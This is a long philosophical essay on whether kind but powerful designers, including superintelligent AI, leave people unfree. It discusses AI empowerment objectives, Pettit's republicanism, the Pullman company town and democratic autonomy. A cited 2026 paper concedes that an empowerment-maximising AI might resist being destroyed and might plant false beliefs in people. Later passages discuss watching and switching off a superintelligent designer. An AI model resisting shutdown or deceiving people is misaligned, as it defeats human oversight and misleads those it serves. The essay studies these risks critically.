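The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a different standard in *Non-Obstruction* (2020). An AI is *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals if people who had any one of those goals would be no worse off with the AI switched on than with it off. Turner wanted the set to be broad because designers may be mistaken about what people want.

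The top-up AI could meet this standard. Switching it on never harms anyone who wants as much money as possible. It obstructs only people with other goals, such as making a fortune unaided. Turner's standard therefore protects people's ability to steer their own lives only if the set of goals includes steering.

### AI systems that aim to preserve human power

Much AI safety research has aimed to build systems that do what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this isn't enough, because a system can change what people intend, and it is often easier to simplify people's goals than to achieve them. They stress that feeling in control is different from being in control, and that nothing in human evolution guarantees we would notice losing control if we still felt we had it. They want AI systems to treat preserving agency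 as a separate objective, with a penalty for any loss of worthwhile goals that a person could have pursued. But they also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge which actions preserve people's agency, because humans won't be able to foresee the effects. That gives the designer a lot of influence over what counts as agency.

More recent work has tried to build or specify such objectives. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to finish the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They used a language model to estimate the likelihood of possible continuations of human-written programs, and trained the assistant on the longest stretch that stayed above a set likelihood. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline assistant 78 per cent of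 the time, accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. These results suggest that an assistant can be more useful by doing less, but the study was small and measured how well people liked and used the assistant over a short period, not whether they had more control over their work in the long run.

Helping one person can reduce someone else's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves her colleagues less able to arrange their own work. They tested the idea in simple simulated grids, where an assistant moves boxes to help one agent while a bystander also tries to move around. An assistant trained only to increase the user's empowerment can make the bystander's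 different actions lead to the same result. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. The assistant's objective made a large difference, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Human colleagues would probably adapt to what the assistant was doing, but the simulated bystanders never did.

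Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace empowerment with a measure of how many goals a person could effectively reach. For each goal she might have, they estimate the probability that she would reach it if she tried. They raise each probability to a power greater than 1, which favours reliable options, then add up the results and take the logarithm. With a power of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, is worth 0.

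Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, extend this to whole populations and work out how an AI with such an objective would probably behave. It would give extra weight to the people with the least power and sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a very long menu. It would also make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. These commitments come close to Yudkowsky's stable rules, although the AI would still be present and acting.

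They acknowledge that the AI might resist being destroyed, and that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. They aren't sure that such deception would be bad, since it would happen only when it increased people's power overall, but they suggest a penalty to discourage it. Yudkowsky's objection to the secret helper seems to apply here too, because people deceived in this way might reach more of their goals but understand less about how they reached them.

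### What the measures miss

More influence isn't always worth having. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. One robot blocks all four goals but gives her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each move she can flip one switch or none, so she has eight options per move and 9 bits of empowerment over three moves. Another robot freezes the switches and lets her reach any goal. She can reach one of the four goals at one of three moments, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore give her the switches, even though all her goals would be blocked.

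Their other example is an interface with its connections crossed. A person has two possible goals, and whenever she pursues one, the interface delivers the result she should have got by pursuing the other. What happens still depends on what she does, and an observer who knew about the crossing could work out which goal she was after. But she never gets what she wants, though she would 90 per cent of the time if the connections weren't crossed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they compare would be a safe objective for an AI.

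She fails only because she keeps using the crossed interface as though it worked normally. If she found out how it was wired, she could get the outcome she wanted by pursuing the other one. Knowing only that someone had tampered with it wouldn't be enough, since she would need to know which connections were crossed. Even that knowledge would help only until the designer changed the wiring.

Counting the goals a person could reach avoids these two failures. It also prevents a designer from raising the score by persuading people to want less, as the fox did with the grapes, because the goals they have given up still count. But for the same reason, the score can't show whether people's wants are their own. If the Planners raised the dairy worker never to think of leaving, she could score as well as a woman who had considered every other life open to her. The score also can't show whether the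 goals she could reach stay within reach only as long as the Planners allow it.

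## The view that a kind designer still leaves people unfree

On the fifth view, the dairy worker is unfree because she depends on the Planners' goodwill, no matter how kind they are or how rarely they interfere. Philosophers call the view *republican* because it comes from the political thought of the Roman Republic.

### The kindly master

In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit explains that, for the Romans, having a boss or master made a person unfree. They illustrated this with a slave whose master is gentle and kind. If this master never gives an order, the slave can get up when he likes, work at what he likes, and see his friends in the evening. But he can do all this only because his master lets him, and nothing would stop the master from changing his mind tomorrow.

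Pettit calls the freedom that this slave lacks freedom as *non-domination*. His 1997 definition, which Luck quotes in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), has three parts. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. he is able to interfere with her,
2. he can do so arbitrarily, and
3. his interference would affect some of the choices open to her.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference when someone removes an option, replaces it with a more burdensome one, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these things. Misrepresenting an option includes manipulating how a person sees it, so a designer can interfere without forbidding anything. Putting salad at eye level, in plain view, hardly seems to count as interference.

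"Arbitrary" power here means unchecked power, even if the person who has it always uses it fairly. In later work, Pettit writes of "uncontrolled" interference instead, as Simpson notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). The choices that matter most are the *basic liberties*, such as speaking, moving house, associating with others and managing one's own affairs. By Pettit's *eyeball test*, people have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye, with no good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

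Other philosophers equate freedom with *non-interference*. Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and thought that all of them must be open, including the ones a person doesn't want to go through. Otherwise, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees but imagines a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors whenever he wants. If the doorkeeper leaves them all open, nobody has interfered, but Pettit thinks the doorkeeper is still in charge. He thinks a slave who keeps his master in a good mood is still unfree, like the prisoner who learns to like prison.

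Interference can also occur without domination. Simpson gives the example of a man who wants to drink less, so he hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set. If she made him wait because she had decided it was good for him, she would dominate him.

The complaint against the Planners therefore doesn't depend on what they did to the dairy worker's wants. They would also dominate a newcomer who arrived at forty with her own tastes, if they could rearrange her life at will.

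### Dependence that people don't notice

On Pettit's account, someone's power over a person can make her unfree even if she doesn't know about it. She may learn only afterwards that another agent could have interfered in her basic liberties, and then realise that she had not been fully free at the time. The agent with the power does have to know about it, since nobody can interfere at will if he doesn't realise that he can.

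One of Pettit's examples is an employer who could dismiss people for speaking out about the government but lets them speak as they wish at election time. Suppose Asha and Carol both work for him. Asha has read her contract, so she cuts the paragraph about factory wages from her letter to the local paper and laughs too long at the employer's jokes. Carol has never noticed the clause about dismissal and sends her own letter as she wrote it. The employer dominates both women, and Carol is no better protected than Asha, though she is more candid. Asha's knowledge gives her a reason to flatter him and censor herself, so he may get the silence he prefers without asking for it.

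A braver employee might know about the clause and publish everything anyway. Pettit would say that she is still unfree, because she has good reason to be afraid, whether or not she feels afraid. By the same standard, the dairy worker's ease around the Planners is very little evidence that she is free, especially as they raised her not to have troubling emotions.

### Sparrow's argument and Luck's reply

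The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once remarked that, if we're lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's account of freedom to argue that we should not want this even from a friendly machine. Luck sets out his argument roughly as follows, using "super-AI" for an AI far smarter than us:

1. People ought to want freedom.
2. If they ought to want freedom, they ought to want a world in which nothing dominates them.
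3. If they ought to want such a world, they ought to prefer that it contain no super-AI, even a friendly one.
4. So people ought to prefer a world without even a friendly super-AI.

The second premise follows easily if freedom is non-domination. The third needs more support, so Sparrow argues that even a friendly super-AI would have the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices. It might interfere only for our good, but it would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Sparrow argues that consulting us first and doing as we asked would not be enough, because citizens must be able to check a government when it fails to convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. He doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence, and we could not look it in the eye as an equal.

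Luck tests the argument by replacing the machine with God. This God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the super-AI, and may never have intervened in the world but could. If the machine's friendliness doesn't prevent domination, God's goodness wouldn't either. We couldn't overthrow God, and we would certainly fail the eyeball test. Anyone whom Sparrow convinces should therefore also hope that there is no God. Kant worried about how certain knowledge of God would affect people's motives, but the problem of domination would exist even if nobody had ever heard of God.

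Some people would cheerfully accept that conclusion, so the comparison doesn't refute anything by itself, but it is a problem for people who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does. Luck thinks they should reject the first premise. He imagines a future in which humanity has become rich, decadent and frightened, and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one version, a friendly super-AI that can't act against human interests lets this happen. In another, the super-AI can act against our interests, and it stops us. Luck prefers the second future, although humanity is less free in it. He concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as we can be while still allowing someone to dominate us for the right reasons.

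This defeats the first premise if that premise means we should want as much freedom as possible, whatever else we lose. But Sparrow doesn't need to claim that much. If freedom is one very important good among others, his argument still gives us a strong reason not to want a friendly super-AI, though other reasons could outweigh it. Luck doesn't challenge the main support for the third premise, because he accepts that the machine would dominate us and that we would lose freedom. He also says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly super-AI would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

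His example also justifies only limited interference. Stopping a massacre is a good reason to interfere, but not a reason to let the same machine decide where people live or what they read. Luck supports his conclusion with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. But Gheaus wants parents to choose the least dominating arrangement they can, and children eventually grow up. Luck himself notes that what is permissible with children may not be permissible with adults.

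### Designers that can't turn unkind

Perhaps a designer could be bound so firmly to people's interests that its power would no longer be arbitrary. Pettit doesn't think good intentions are enough, because freedom requires independence even from "the goodwill of others". Moral commitment isn't enough either, since people abandon their principles out of weakness or malice. But Simpson points out that Pettit has allowed an exception for an inner check that disables a person as a phobia does. Someone with a paralysing fear of heights has no power to push you off a roof if he would have to climb onto it first.

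Sparrow doubts that a machine with such fixed limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck reasonably replies that you presumably can't form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent. So a machine that couldn't want to harm us seems conceivable, whether or not anyone could build it.

Whether a kind designer leaves people unfree depends largely on what constrains the designer. Suppose a machine allocates a town's housing and can't do anything it believes would be bad for the residents. It concludes that Mrs Okafor, who is eighty and loves her flat, would be better off near her daughter, and it moves her. The machine is incapable of malice, but it still imposes its own view of her interests on her. Pettit regards such paternalism as a clear case of domination. If the machine couldn't move any resident who refused, it would have no arbitrary power over where she lives,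 and republicans should accept that the objection succeeds for that choice.

Even then, someone may be able to change the limits. If the machine can change them, Mrs Okafor keeps her flat only with its permission, and if the housing department can, she depends on the department.

### Whether everybody dominates everybody

A different objection is that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, no one is ever free. The political philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit discusses at length, asks whether other people would interfere with you if every other will, individual or collective, turned against you. They plausibly would, and you can never remove that possibility, since your neighbours could always band together.

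Simpson develops the objection with a case in which three masters share a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could together. If only one wants to interfere, the slave depends on each of the other two not to join in. Simpson argues that the slave is no freer if all three are kind, because he still depends on their goodwill and would still be wise to keep them happy.

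Pettit's more realistic example is a young Dalit, a member of the group that India's caste system treats as untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker. At first, an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him, so his safety depends on whether any bystanders join in. Later, every villager comes to reject the caste system, and he draws water without worrying. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit says a master's convictions can't make his slave free.

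Simpson thinks this creates a dilemma for republicans. If citizens can't act together against their government, the government dominates them. If they can, they can also act together against any individual citizen.

Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent that already has the power to interfere from one that might come to exist. Only an existing agent can dominate anyone. He describes a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him up if he told you to leave. That group dominates you, but it would not if its members were just as willing to act and had no idea that the others felt the same way.

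Pettit also doesn't think that citizens who can check a government must be able to persecute individuals. Simpson uses the word *team* for people who can act together without forming an organised body with a will of its own. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) gives the example of consumers who join a boycott. They cooperate for a limited purpose and can't simply turn to any other project they like. Pettit now compares a democratic people to lifesavers on a beach, who have ready plans for a few kinds of emergency. Drivers share a plan for avoiding collisions, but that doesn't give them a plan for attacking cyclists.

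These replies deal with Kolodny's objection better than with Simpson's village. Republicans can say that no villager has the power to attack the young man at will, because any attacker would need a partner and couldn't find one. Each villager's refusal is an external check on the others. But the young man's safety still depends on what the villagers believe, and in a small village they could soon form a plan if they changed their minds. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying to some extent on other people's civic virtue, and this seems right about life among neighbours.

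Relying on a designer's self-restraint is less comforting than relying on a neighbour's. The Planners are a board that can make decisions and carry them out, and a superintelligent caretaker could act alone. If we accepted their self-restraint as readily as our neighbours', we would also have to say that a sufficiently virtuous master leaves his slave free. Simpson suggests that the real wrong in that case may be the slave's lower status.

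Kolodny agrees that inferiority is the deeper complaint. As Pettit reports his view, people have a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Only a human individual can be someone's superior in this sense, so a state can't be, although its officials can. This would also exclude a machine. Pettit adds that, on Kolodny's view, a powerful person can end the inferiority by changing his attitude. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, law and culture give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit says the view implies that her problem would disappear if Torvald had nothing but goodwill and regretted his power, even if the law stayed the same. Kolodny's account may better explain what is humiliating about life under Frazier, but it gives Mrs Okafor no complaint against the housing machine, which could move her out of her home without being her social superior.

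### Sharing control of a powerful designer

Frazier justifies the Planners' power by its results and by their expertise. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, a chapter on what could morally justify a state's power, considers justifications based on benefits and merit. But it argues that individuals escape domination only if they control the state.

An individual citizen can't expect the state to do whatever she commands, since her neighbours would command something else. Pettit proposes that citizens constrain the state together, in a way that also protects each of them. As Simpson explains it, each person has an equal share of influence, because anyone with a larger share would dominate the rest. The people must also be disposed to resist a government that ignores them. Otherwise, they would keep their influence only as long as the government let them.

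Pettit describes three powers that citizens would have to take away from the state. The first is the power to keep them within its borders against their will, which a constitution can forbid. The second is the power to single people out for worse treatment. Removing it requires general, stable and public laws, and courts that the government doesn't control. The third is the power to impose whatever uniform laws it likes. Elections help with this, but Pettit also wants *contestation*, meaning that any person or group can challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

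His standard for judging the whole system is the *tough-luck test*. Suppose the government decides to build a prison behind your house. The system passes only if you have good reason to think that this was just bad luck, and that a properly working system would have made the same decision even if no official had anything against you. You may still campaign to reverse the decision.

Simpson and Kolodny doubt that a tiny share of influence gives anyone control, even if everybody's share is equal. One voter among forty million can't direct the government. But she can be protected by a court that makes the government obey its own rules, or by a newspaper that embarrasses it over its decisions, and this protection matters more to her than the weight of her vote. Walden Two's residents have neither the vote nor the protection. The ten-year limit on a Planner's service is the sort of rule Pettit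 would welcome, but Frazier gives residents no say in keeping or changing it.

People can sometimes control an agent far more capable than they are. A patient who can't evaluate her surgeon's technique can still refuse the operation. Her refusal works because the hospital will respect it even if the surgeon disagrees, and because she has reasonably honest information about her condition. A much more capable designer could undermine both safeguards. It might get around a refusal, or influence what people hear so that they never think of refusing. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so such a designer could interfere constantly without anyone complaining to the courts.

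His comparison with lifesavers suggests a further difficulty, because a team of citizens has plans for a limited range of situations, while a government can make new plans as circumstances change. Limited plans may be enough against a human government, since officials are about as clever as the people watching them and need many others to cooperate. A superintelligent designer could look for situations the citizens' plans don't cover, and would probably find them before the citizens did.

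People might use other machines to watch the designer. Simpson argues that whenever human beings protect us, we depend on their will, but remarks that machines might one day protect us unintentionally. A simple device that cut the designer's power supply whenever it exceeded a fixed limit would provide this kind of protection. A watcher clever enough to judge the designer's plans would probably have a will of its own, and people would then need a way to control the watcher.

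Luck notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he describes, which may suggest that Pettit trusts such creatures more than Sparrow does. But an incorruptible machine that administered a republic's laws, and that citizens could overrule or switch off, would be an unusually good civil servant. Citizens would have to secure those powers before the machine could stop them from doing so, because afterwards they could get them only with its permission.

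## The view that a say over the arrangements restores agency

On the sixth view, the dairy worker would get her agency back if she had a recognised say in how the Planners run the community. Republicans also want her to have a say, mainly as protection. Supporters of the sixth view think helping to make the arrangements would be worth something to her even if nobody was likely to abuse them.

In the novel, Frazier can simply say that the residents don't want a voice. A real model town in Illinois is better evidence of what happens when a generous designer doesn't give residents a say.

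### Pullman

The Pullman Palace Car Company made railway carriages. In the early 1880s its president, George Pullman, built a town near Chicago for the workers. He expected attractive surroundings to make them healthier and more productive, and the rents to earn a good return. The economist Richard Ely spent ten days there and described the town in *Pullman* (1885). More than 8,000 people lived on wide streets in well-kept brick buildings, and even the cheapest flats had running water and gas. The town had a theatre, shops under a glass roof and a library of 6,000 books. About seven residents in a thousand died each year, compared with fifteen in the rest of the district.

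The company owned all the land and buildings, and it could end a lease at ten days' notice without giving a reason. According to Library of America's *A Modern Lear* (2022), it also banned town meetings and required clubs to get its approval. Managers discouraged some workers who wanted to insure one another against accidents. When a Baptist minister publicly sided with an evicted family, his congregation gradually deserted him. Ely wrote of the typical resident that "everything is done for him, nothing by him". He found people so afraid to criticise the town that he resorted to questioning its shoemakers while they sewed buttons on his wife's boots.

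The company's account, *The Strike at Pullman*, said residents lived under the laws of the local village and later of Chicago, and that the company was only their landlord. But Ely couldn't find one resident on the village's board or staff who wasn't also an officer of a Pullman company.

Trade collapsed in 1893. The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike*, an extract from the official inquiry, says that the company cut wages by an average of about 25 per cent between September 1893 and May 1894 but didn't reduce its rents or its managers' salaries. Another extract, *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, records that the company paid $2.88 million in dividends in the year to July 1894, up from $2.52 million the year before.

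Many of the workers joined the American Railway Union in March 1894, and in May they went on strike. When civic leaders urged arbitration, the company replied that there was nothing to arbitrate. According to Snapshots of the Past's *Jane Addams, George Pullman, and King Lear*, the union began a national boycott of Pullman carriages in June, federal troops entered Chicago in July, and the workers had lost by August. The commission's report, reproduced in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*, adds that anyone who then wanted a job had to leave the union.

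The social reformer Jane Addams had tried to mediate. In "A Modern Lear", a speech printed in 1912 and reproduced by the Catt Center, she compared George Pullman to Shakespeare's king, who gives his daughters a kingdom, expects gratitude, and can't forgive Cordelia for having a mind of her own. Addams argued that Pullman had seen himself as a benefactor for so long that he could no longer imagine being wrong. He planned a beautiful town without its residents' consent, assumed he knew what his workers needed, and refused them a union that could have told him. Philanthropists do harm, Addams said, as long as they are "good to people" rather than "with them". She also criticised the workers, because she thought that if they wanted emancipation only for themselves, they would end up treating their employer as possessively as he had treated the town.

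The strike supports the sixth view less clearly than Addams's speech suggests. The workers walked out over pay, rent and their treatment in the workshops, not over the right to vote on town affairs, and the commission says the system's defects caused no disturbance while business was good. Still, once wages fell, residents had no way to get their rents reconsidered except by stopping work. Ely had also noticed discontent in the good years. Residents admired anyone who "beat the company", and one woman said living there felt like camping out.

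### Exit, voice and the ladder

The economist Albert Hirschman developed a theory of exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a school or a state gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave (exit) or complain (voice). If they leave, the managers learn that something is wrong but not what. Managers learn more from complaints, but complaining takes effort and they can ignore it. A threat to leave makes a complaint more persuasive. Yet when leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty can help by keeping them there to argue for a while.

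People left Pullman often. The woman who compared it to camping had lived there for two years, and only three of the families she knew had been there when she arrived. George Pullman, in his *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission* (1894), pointed out that over 1,100 of the shop employees either owned their homes or lived outside the town. The commission didn't think this made tenants free to go. Workers believed the company favoured its own tenants when jobs were scarce, so fear of losing their work kept them there. The threat to leave was therefore weakest during the depression, when tenants most needed it.

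How much say people have also varies. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, ranked eight kinds of participation in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969).

| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | The company sets up a residents' committee to win support for its plans | Non-participation |
| 2. Therapy | It treats complaints as a problem with the people who complain | Non-participation |
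| 3. Informing | It announces the new rents | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | It asks for opinions and may ignore them | Tokenism |
| 5. Placation | It gives a few residents seats on a board that can outvote them | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and company negotiate and share decisions | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents have a majority or a veto on some matters | Citizen power |
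| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the town | Citizen power |

Frazier's staff, who watch residents for undesired consequences, don't even reach the fourth rung, because they don't ask anybody anything.

The ladder measures how much power people have over a question, but not whether the question matters. Pullman's company bought wallpaper in bulk and sent a man round the poorer houses with samples. Ely says that friends and neighbours came to discuss the colours. Tenants had the final choice, but what they chose made no difference to the company. Ely preferred the "Social Palace" at Guise in France, where workers elected committees from among themselves to manage its affairs.

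### Making the rules one lives under

Having a say can help people get what they want, and philosophers have argued that it also changes whose rules they live under. Jean-Jacques Rousseau claimed in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people are free when they obey a law they have given themselves. Citizens do this together by voting on general laws that bind them all equally. Each citizen shares in the *general will*, which aims at the common good. Rousseau thought an outvoted citizen remains free because the vote shows him he was mistaken about the general will. This is hard to believe, since majorities can also be mistaken about the common good.

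Rousseau also describes a designer. He thinks a new people needs a lawgiver wise enough to draft its laws and even to reshape its citizens' characters, but only the people may enact those laws. Frazier could have been such a lawgiver if the residents had been able to reject his code.

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) asks what would be wrong with colonial rule if it were just and benevolent. Much colonial rule was neither. In King Leopold's Congo, officials held families hostage until the men had collected enough rubber. But from 1919 the League of Nations supervised some colonies to see that their rulers governed in the inhabitants' interest. If this had worked perfectly, and people's only interest in government were in being well governed, the inhabitants would have had nothing to complain about. Stilz expects most people to reject that conclusion. She argues that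 people want to be "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers", and have an interest in deciding together how to order their collective life.

Stilz doesn't think representation always satisfies this interest. An empire of sixty million could give the vote to two million people in a colony, who might still feel they were taking part in someone else's project. On her view, colonised peoples had a claim to be partners in institutions they could reasonably affirm. The dairy worker already affirms Walden Two, but she isn't a partner in it.

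James Wilson's *An Autonomy-Based Argument for Democracy* (2021) links the right to a say more directly to design. He argues that one person directs another's will by shaping the context in which she chooses. People in any society do this to one another continually, so he thinks each is entitled to equal authority over the terms on which they do it. If he is right, the Planners owe the dairy worker a say because they shape her choices, even if they shape them well.

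Lovett and Zuehl (2022), in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, explain in more detail what people gain by making rules together. They imagine replacing the legislature with an algorithm from a reliable deity, which produces perfectly just laws for whatever conditions society is in. Nobody would have power over anyone else, since all citizens would be equally powerless, and an algorithm plausibly can't coerce anyone. Yet they think we would lose something valuable, which they call *democratic autonomy*. Citizens have it when they are joint authors of their political affairs, meaning that their joint intentions bring those affairs about. A group has a joint intention to do something if:

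1. each member aims at the group's doing it,
2. each has a plan to contribute, and the plans fit together, and
3. most members are disposed to do their part when they think enough others will do theirs, and not otherwise.

A jazz quartet meets these conditions. Each player wants the group to play well and has a part, and the clarinettist changes tempo when the drummer does.

People don't become the authors of an arrangement just by approving of it. A popular dictator's subjects aren't the authors of his rule if he would stay in power even after they came to hate him. If they could easily remove him, they would be the authors of his rule, but still not of his policies. Similarly, if the residents of Walden Two could dismiss the Planners and chose to keep them, they would be the authors of the Planners' rule but not of the soup lesson.

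Much of this depends on sharing the intuition about the algorithm. Lovett and Zuehl compare the algorithm to a rigid constitution that people long dead wrote for us. Kolodny, who bases the value of democracy on social equality, thinks such a constitution is bad only if it has bad results. Someone who agrees with him will see no loss in a legislature that is always right.

### One vote among a million

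Even if joint authorship is valuable, each resident's share of it may seem negligible. Suppose *n* other people each vote yes or no independently, with equal probability, and *n* is even. One more vote decides the matter only if the others tie. The probability of a tie is:

*P* = *n*! / (2ⁿ × ((*n*/2)!)²) ≈ √(2 / (π*n*))

With four other voters, 6 of the 16 equally likely combinations of votes are ties, so the chance of casting the deciding vote is 37.5 per cent. With 1,000 others it is about 2.5 per cent, and with a million about 0.08 per cent.

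A single vote is most likely to decide the result when the electorate is evenly split. If each of the other voters has a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie is still about 2.1 per cent among 1,000 of them, but roughly 1 in 10⁹⁰ among a million. If instead nobody knows how popular the proposal is, and every level of support is equally likely, the chance is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of other voters, or about one in a million when *n* is a million.

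Lovett and Zuehl reply that a cause doesn't have to be decisive. A vote for the winning side contributes to the win even if that side would have won without it, just as each atom in a brick contributes to breaking a window. They also argue that a person's authorship depends on how much the joint intention achieved, so it doesn't shrink in proportion to her individual influence. An intention may achieve more because millions of people share it.

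This reply shows how a voter can take part in what a group does, but taking part doesn't give her control over the result. Suppose the dairy worker wants to end the soup lesson, and 600 of her 1,000 neighbours vote with her. The lesson ends because of what she and the others did together. If only three neighbours had agreed with her, her vote would have changed nothing. Lovett and Zuehl accept that people on the losing side did not author that decision. Losers may have won earlier votes, and they may agree with the winners about the broad policy but not the details. But a permanent minority gets much less out of having a say.

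So people have some reason to make decisions in small groups where they can, and to keep some decisions from being put to a vote at all. Lovett and Zuehl consider a country that votes on whom each person should marry. You would often be outvoted about your own marriage, and even if you won, you could easily have lost. A vote on the dairy's working hours therefore couldn't make up for losing the choice of whether to work there.

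### Who sets the questions and shapes the answers

Majorities, too, can have less influence than they appear to have if the designer controls the agenda. Suppose three residents are deciding what to do with an empty field. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

- Ines: allotments, playground, car park
- Ben: playground, car park, allotments
- Cora: car park, allotments, playground

Suppose three people are voting on how to use a piece of land. By two votes to one, they prefer allotments to a playground, a playground to a car park, and a car park to allotments. A designer who wants the car park can first hold a vote between the allotments and the playground. The allotments win, then lose to the car park in a second vote. By changing the order of the votes, the designer could get either of the other results, although everyone votes freely and honestly.

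The designer can also leave important options off the list or overrule unwelcome answers. Lovett and Zuehl say that a person choosing among five hundred nearly identical cereals has little room to be the author of her breakfast. They also imagine a country whose voters elect a right-wing party, but where a foreign power would have staged a coup if the Communists had won. The voters get the government they chose, but Lovett and Zuehl think their authorship is impaired. Residents can deal with some of these problems if they can propose questions themselves, change the voting rules, and contest decisions in the ways Pettit recommends.

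A designer's influence over opinions is harder to correct. Lovett (2020) argues that if voters are as irrational and malleable as many political scientists believe, other people influence their choices in ways that undermine democratic autonomy. The Planners would probably win a referendum held tomorrow, because they raised the voters. The voters' contentment with having no say might be an adaptive preference, and the vote would make it look like a mandate.

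But designers don't always succeed in shaping opinions. George Pullman controlled his workers' homes, chose their library books and permitted no independent newspaper, and they still came to disagree with him. They had help from a national union and, according to Addams, met in a saloon hall in a neighbouring town. Frazier's influence starts in the nursery, so his residents would find it much harder to form their own opinions. They would need teachers, books and meeting places that the Planners didn't control, and probably some time to use them before the vote.

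Lovett and Zuehl agree that people can't fully be authors of their political affairs if someone has manipulated them into their convictions. They add that we may owe such people a vote anyway, as parents may owe grown children the right to make their own decisions even when the children's wills aren't authentic. This seems right, especially when the alternative is to leave the decision to the manipulator.

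### Asking people whose answers one can predict

A vote lets people correct a designer's mistaken predictions about them. Holding one might seem a waste of time if the designer could predict votes with 99 per cent accuracy. But it would still get about ten people in every thousand wrong, and without a vote they would have no chance to correct it. This reason for voting would not apply if the designer never made a mistake.

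Predicted consent is a belief about what someone would say. When a person actually consents, she does something that changes what other people may do to her. A surgeon may be certain that a patient will agree to an operation, but he still has to ask, because he has no permission to operate until she agrees. She can also attach conditions to her consent or withdraw it, which she can't do with someone else's prediction.

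Lovett and Zuehl discuss a related case, in which ordinary citizens chosen by lottery sit in the legislature. A defender might say that the rest of us would have voted the same way if we had been there. They call such hypothetical connections "immaterial" because, in their view, authorship requires people's actual will to cause the policy.

That answer works less well against a designer that detects what people already want, because their actual opinions then do cause the policy, through the designer's prediction. On Yudkowsky's reasoning about Newcomb's problem, the policy also depends on how they would vote, since a different vote would have meant a different prediction. Lovett and Zuehl say only that if a third party constantly arranged the world to fulfil people's joint intentions, the result "may not" count as expressing those intentions.

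Their account of joint intention suggests a better reply. People who share an intention adjust to one another, and they can't do this if a designer privately works out each person's opinion. The designer could make a thousand accurate predictions about the soup lesson without the dairy worker learning anything about her neighbours. At a meeting, she could learn that twenty other parents also disliked the lesson, persuade several more, and plan with them how to replace it. A designer could perhaps predict the whole meeting, but unless it took place, the residents wouldn't have made a decision together.

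Predicting what people want can be legitimate. A doctor often has to guess what an unconscious patient would want. Residents might also vote to let a machine set the bus timetable by predicting their preferences, provided they could end the arrangement later. They would then have actually consented to its use of predictions.

### Why a designer would listen

A designer can hold a fair vote and ignore the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, able to work and willing to cooperate. We seldom notice the second reason because no society has ever been able to do without people.

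In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would earn much less and so have less to spend and less influence over what firms produce. Employers could replace strikers with machines. A government that depended on taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxes their wages.

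Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that anyone plans this. Firms that insist on human supervision may lose business to firms that don't. Successful firms can then use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which makes it harder to use law or culture to protect people's economic power. For a while, people might grow richer as their influence declined, so they might not notice the change. Even AI systems that did exactly what their designers and owners wanted could make most people unnecessary.

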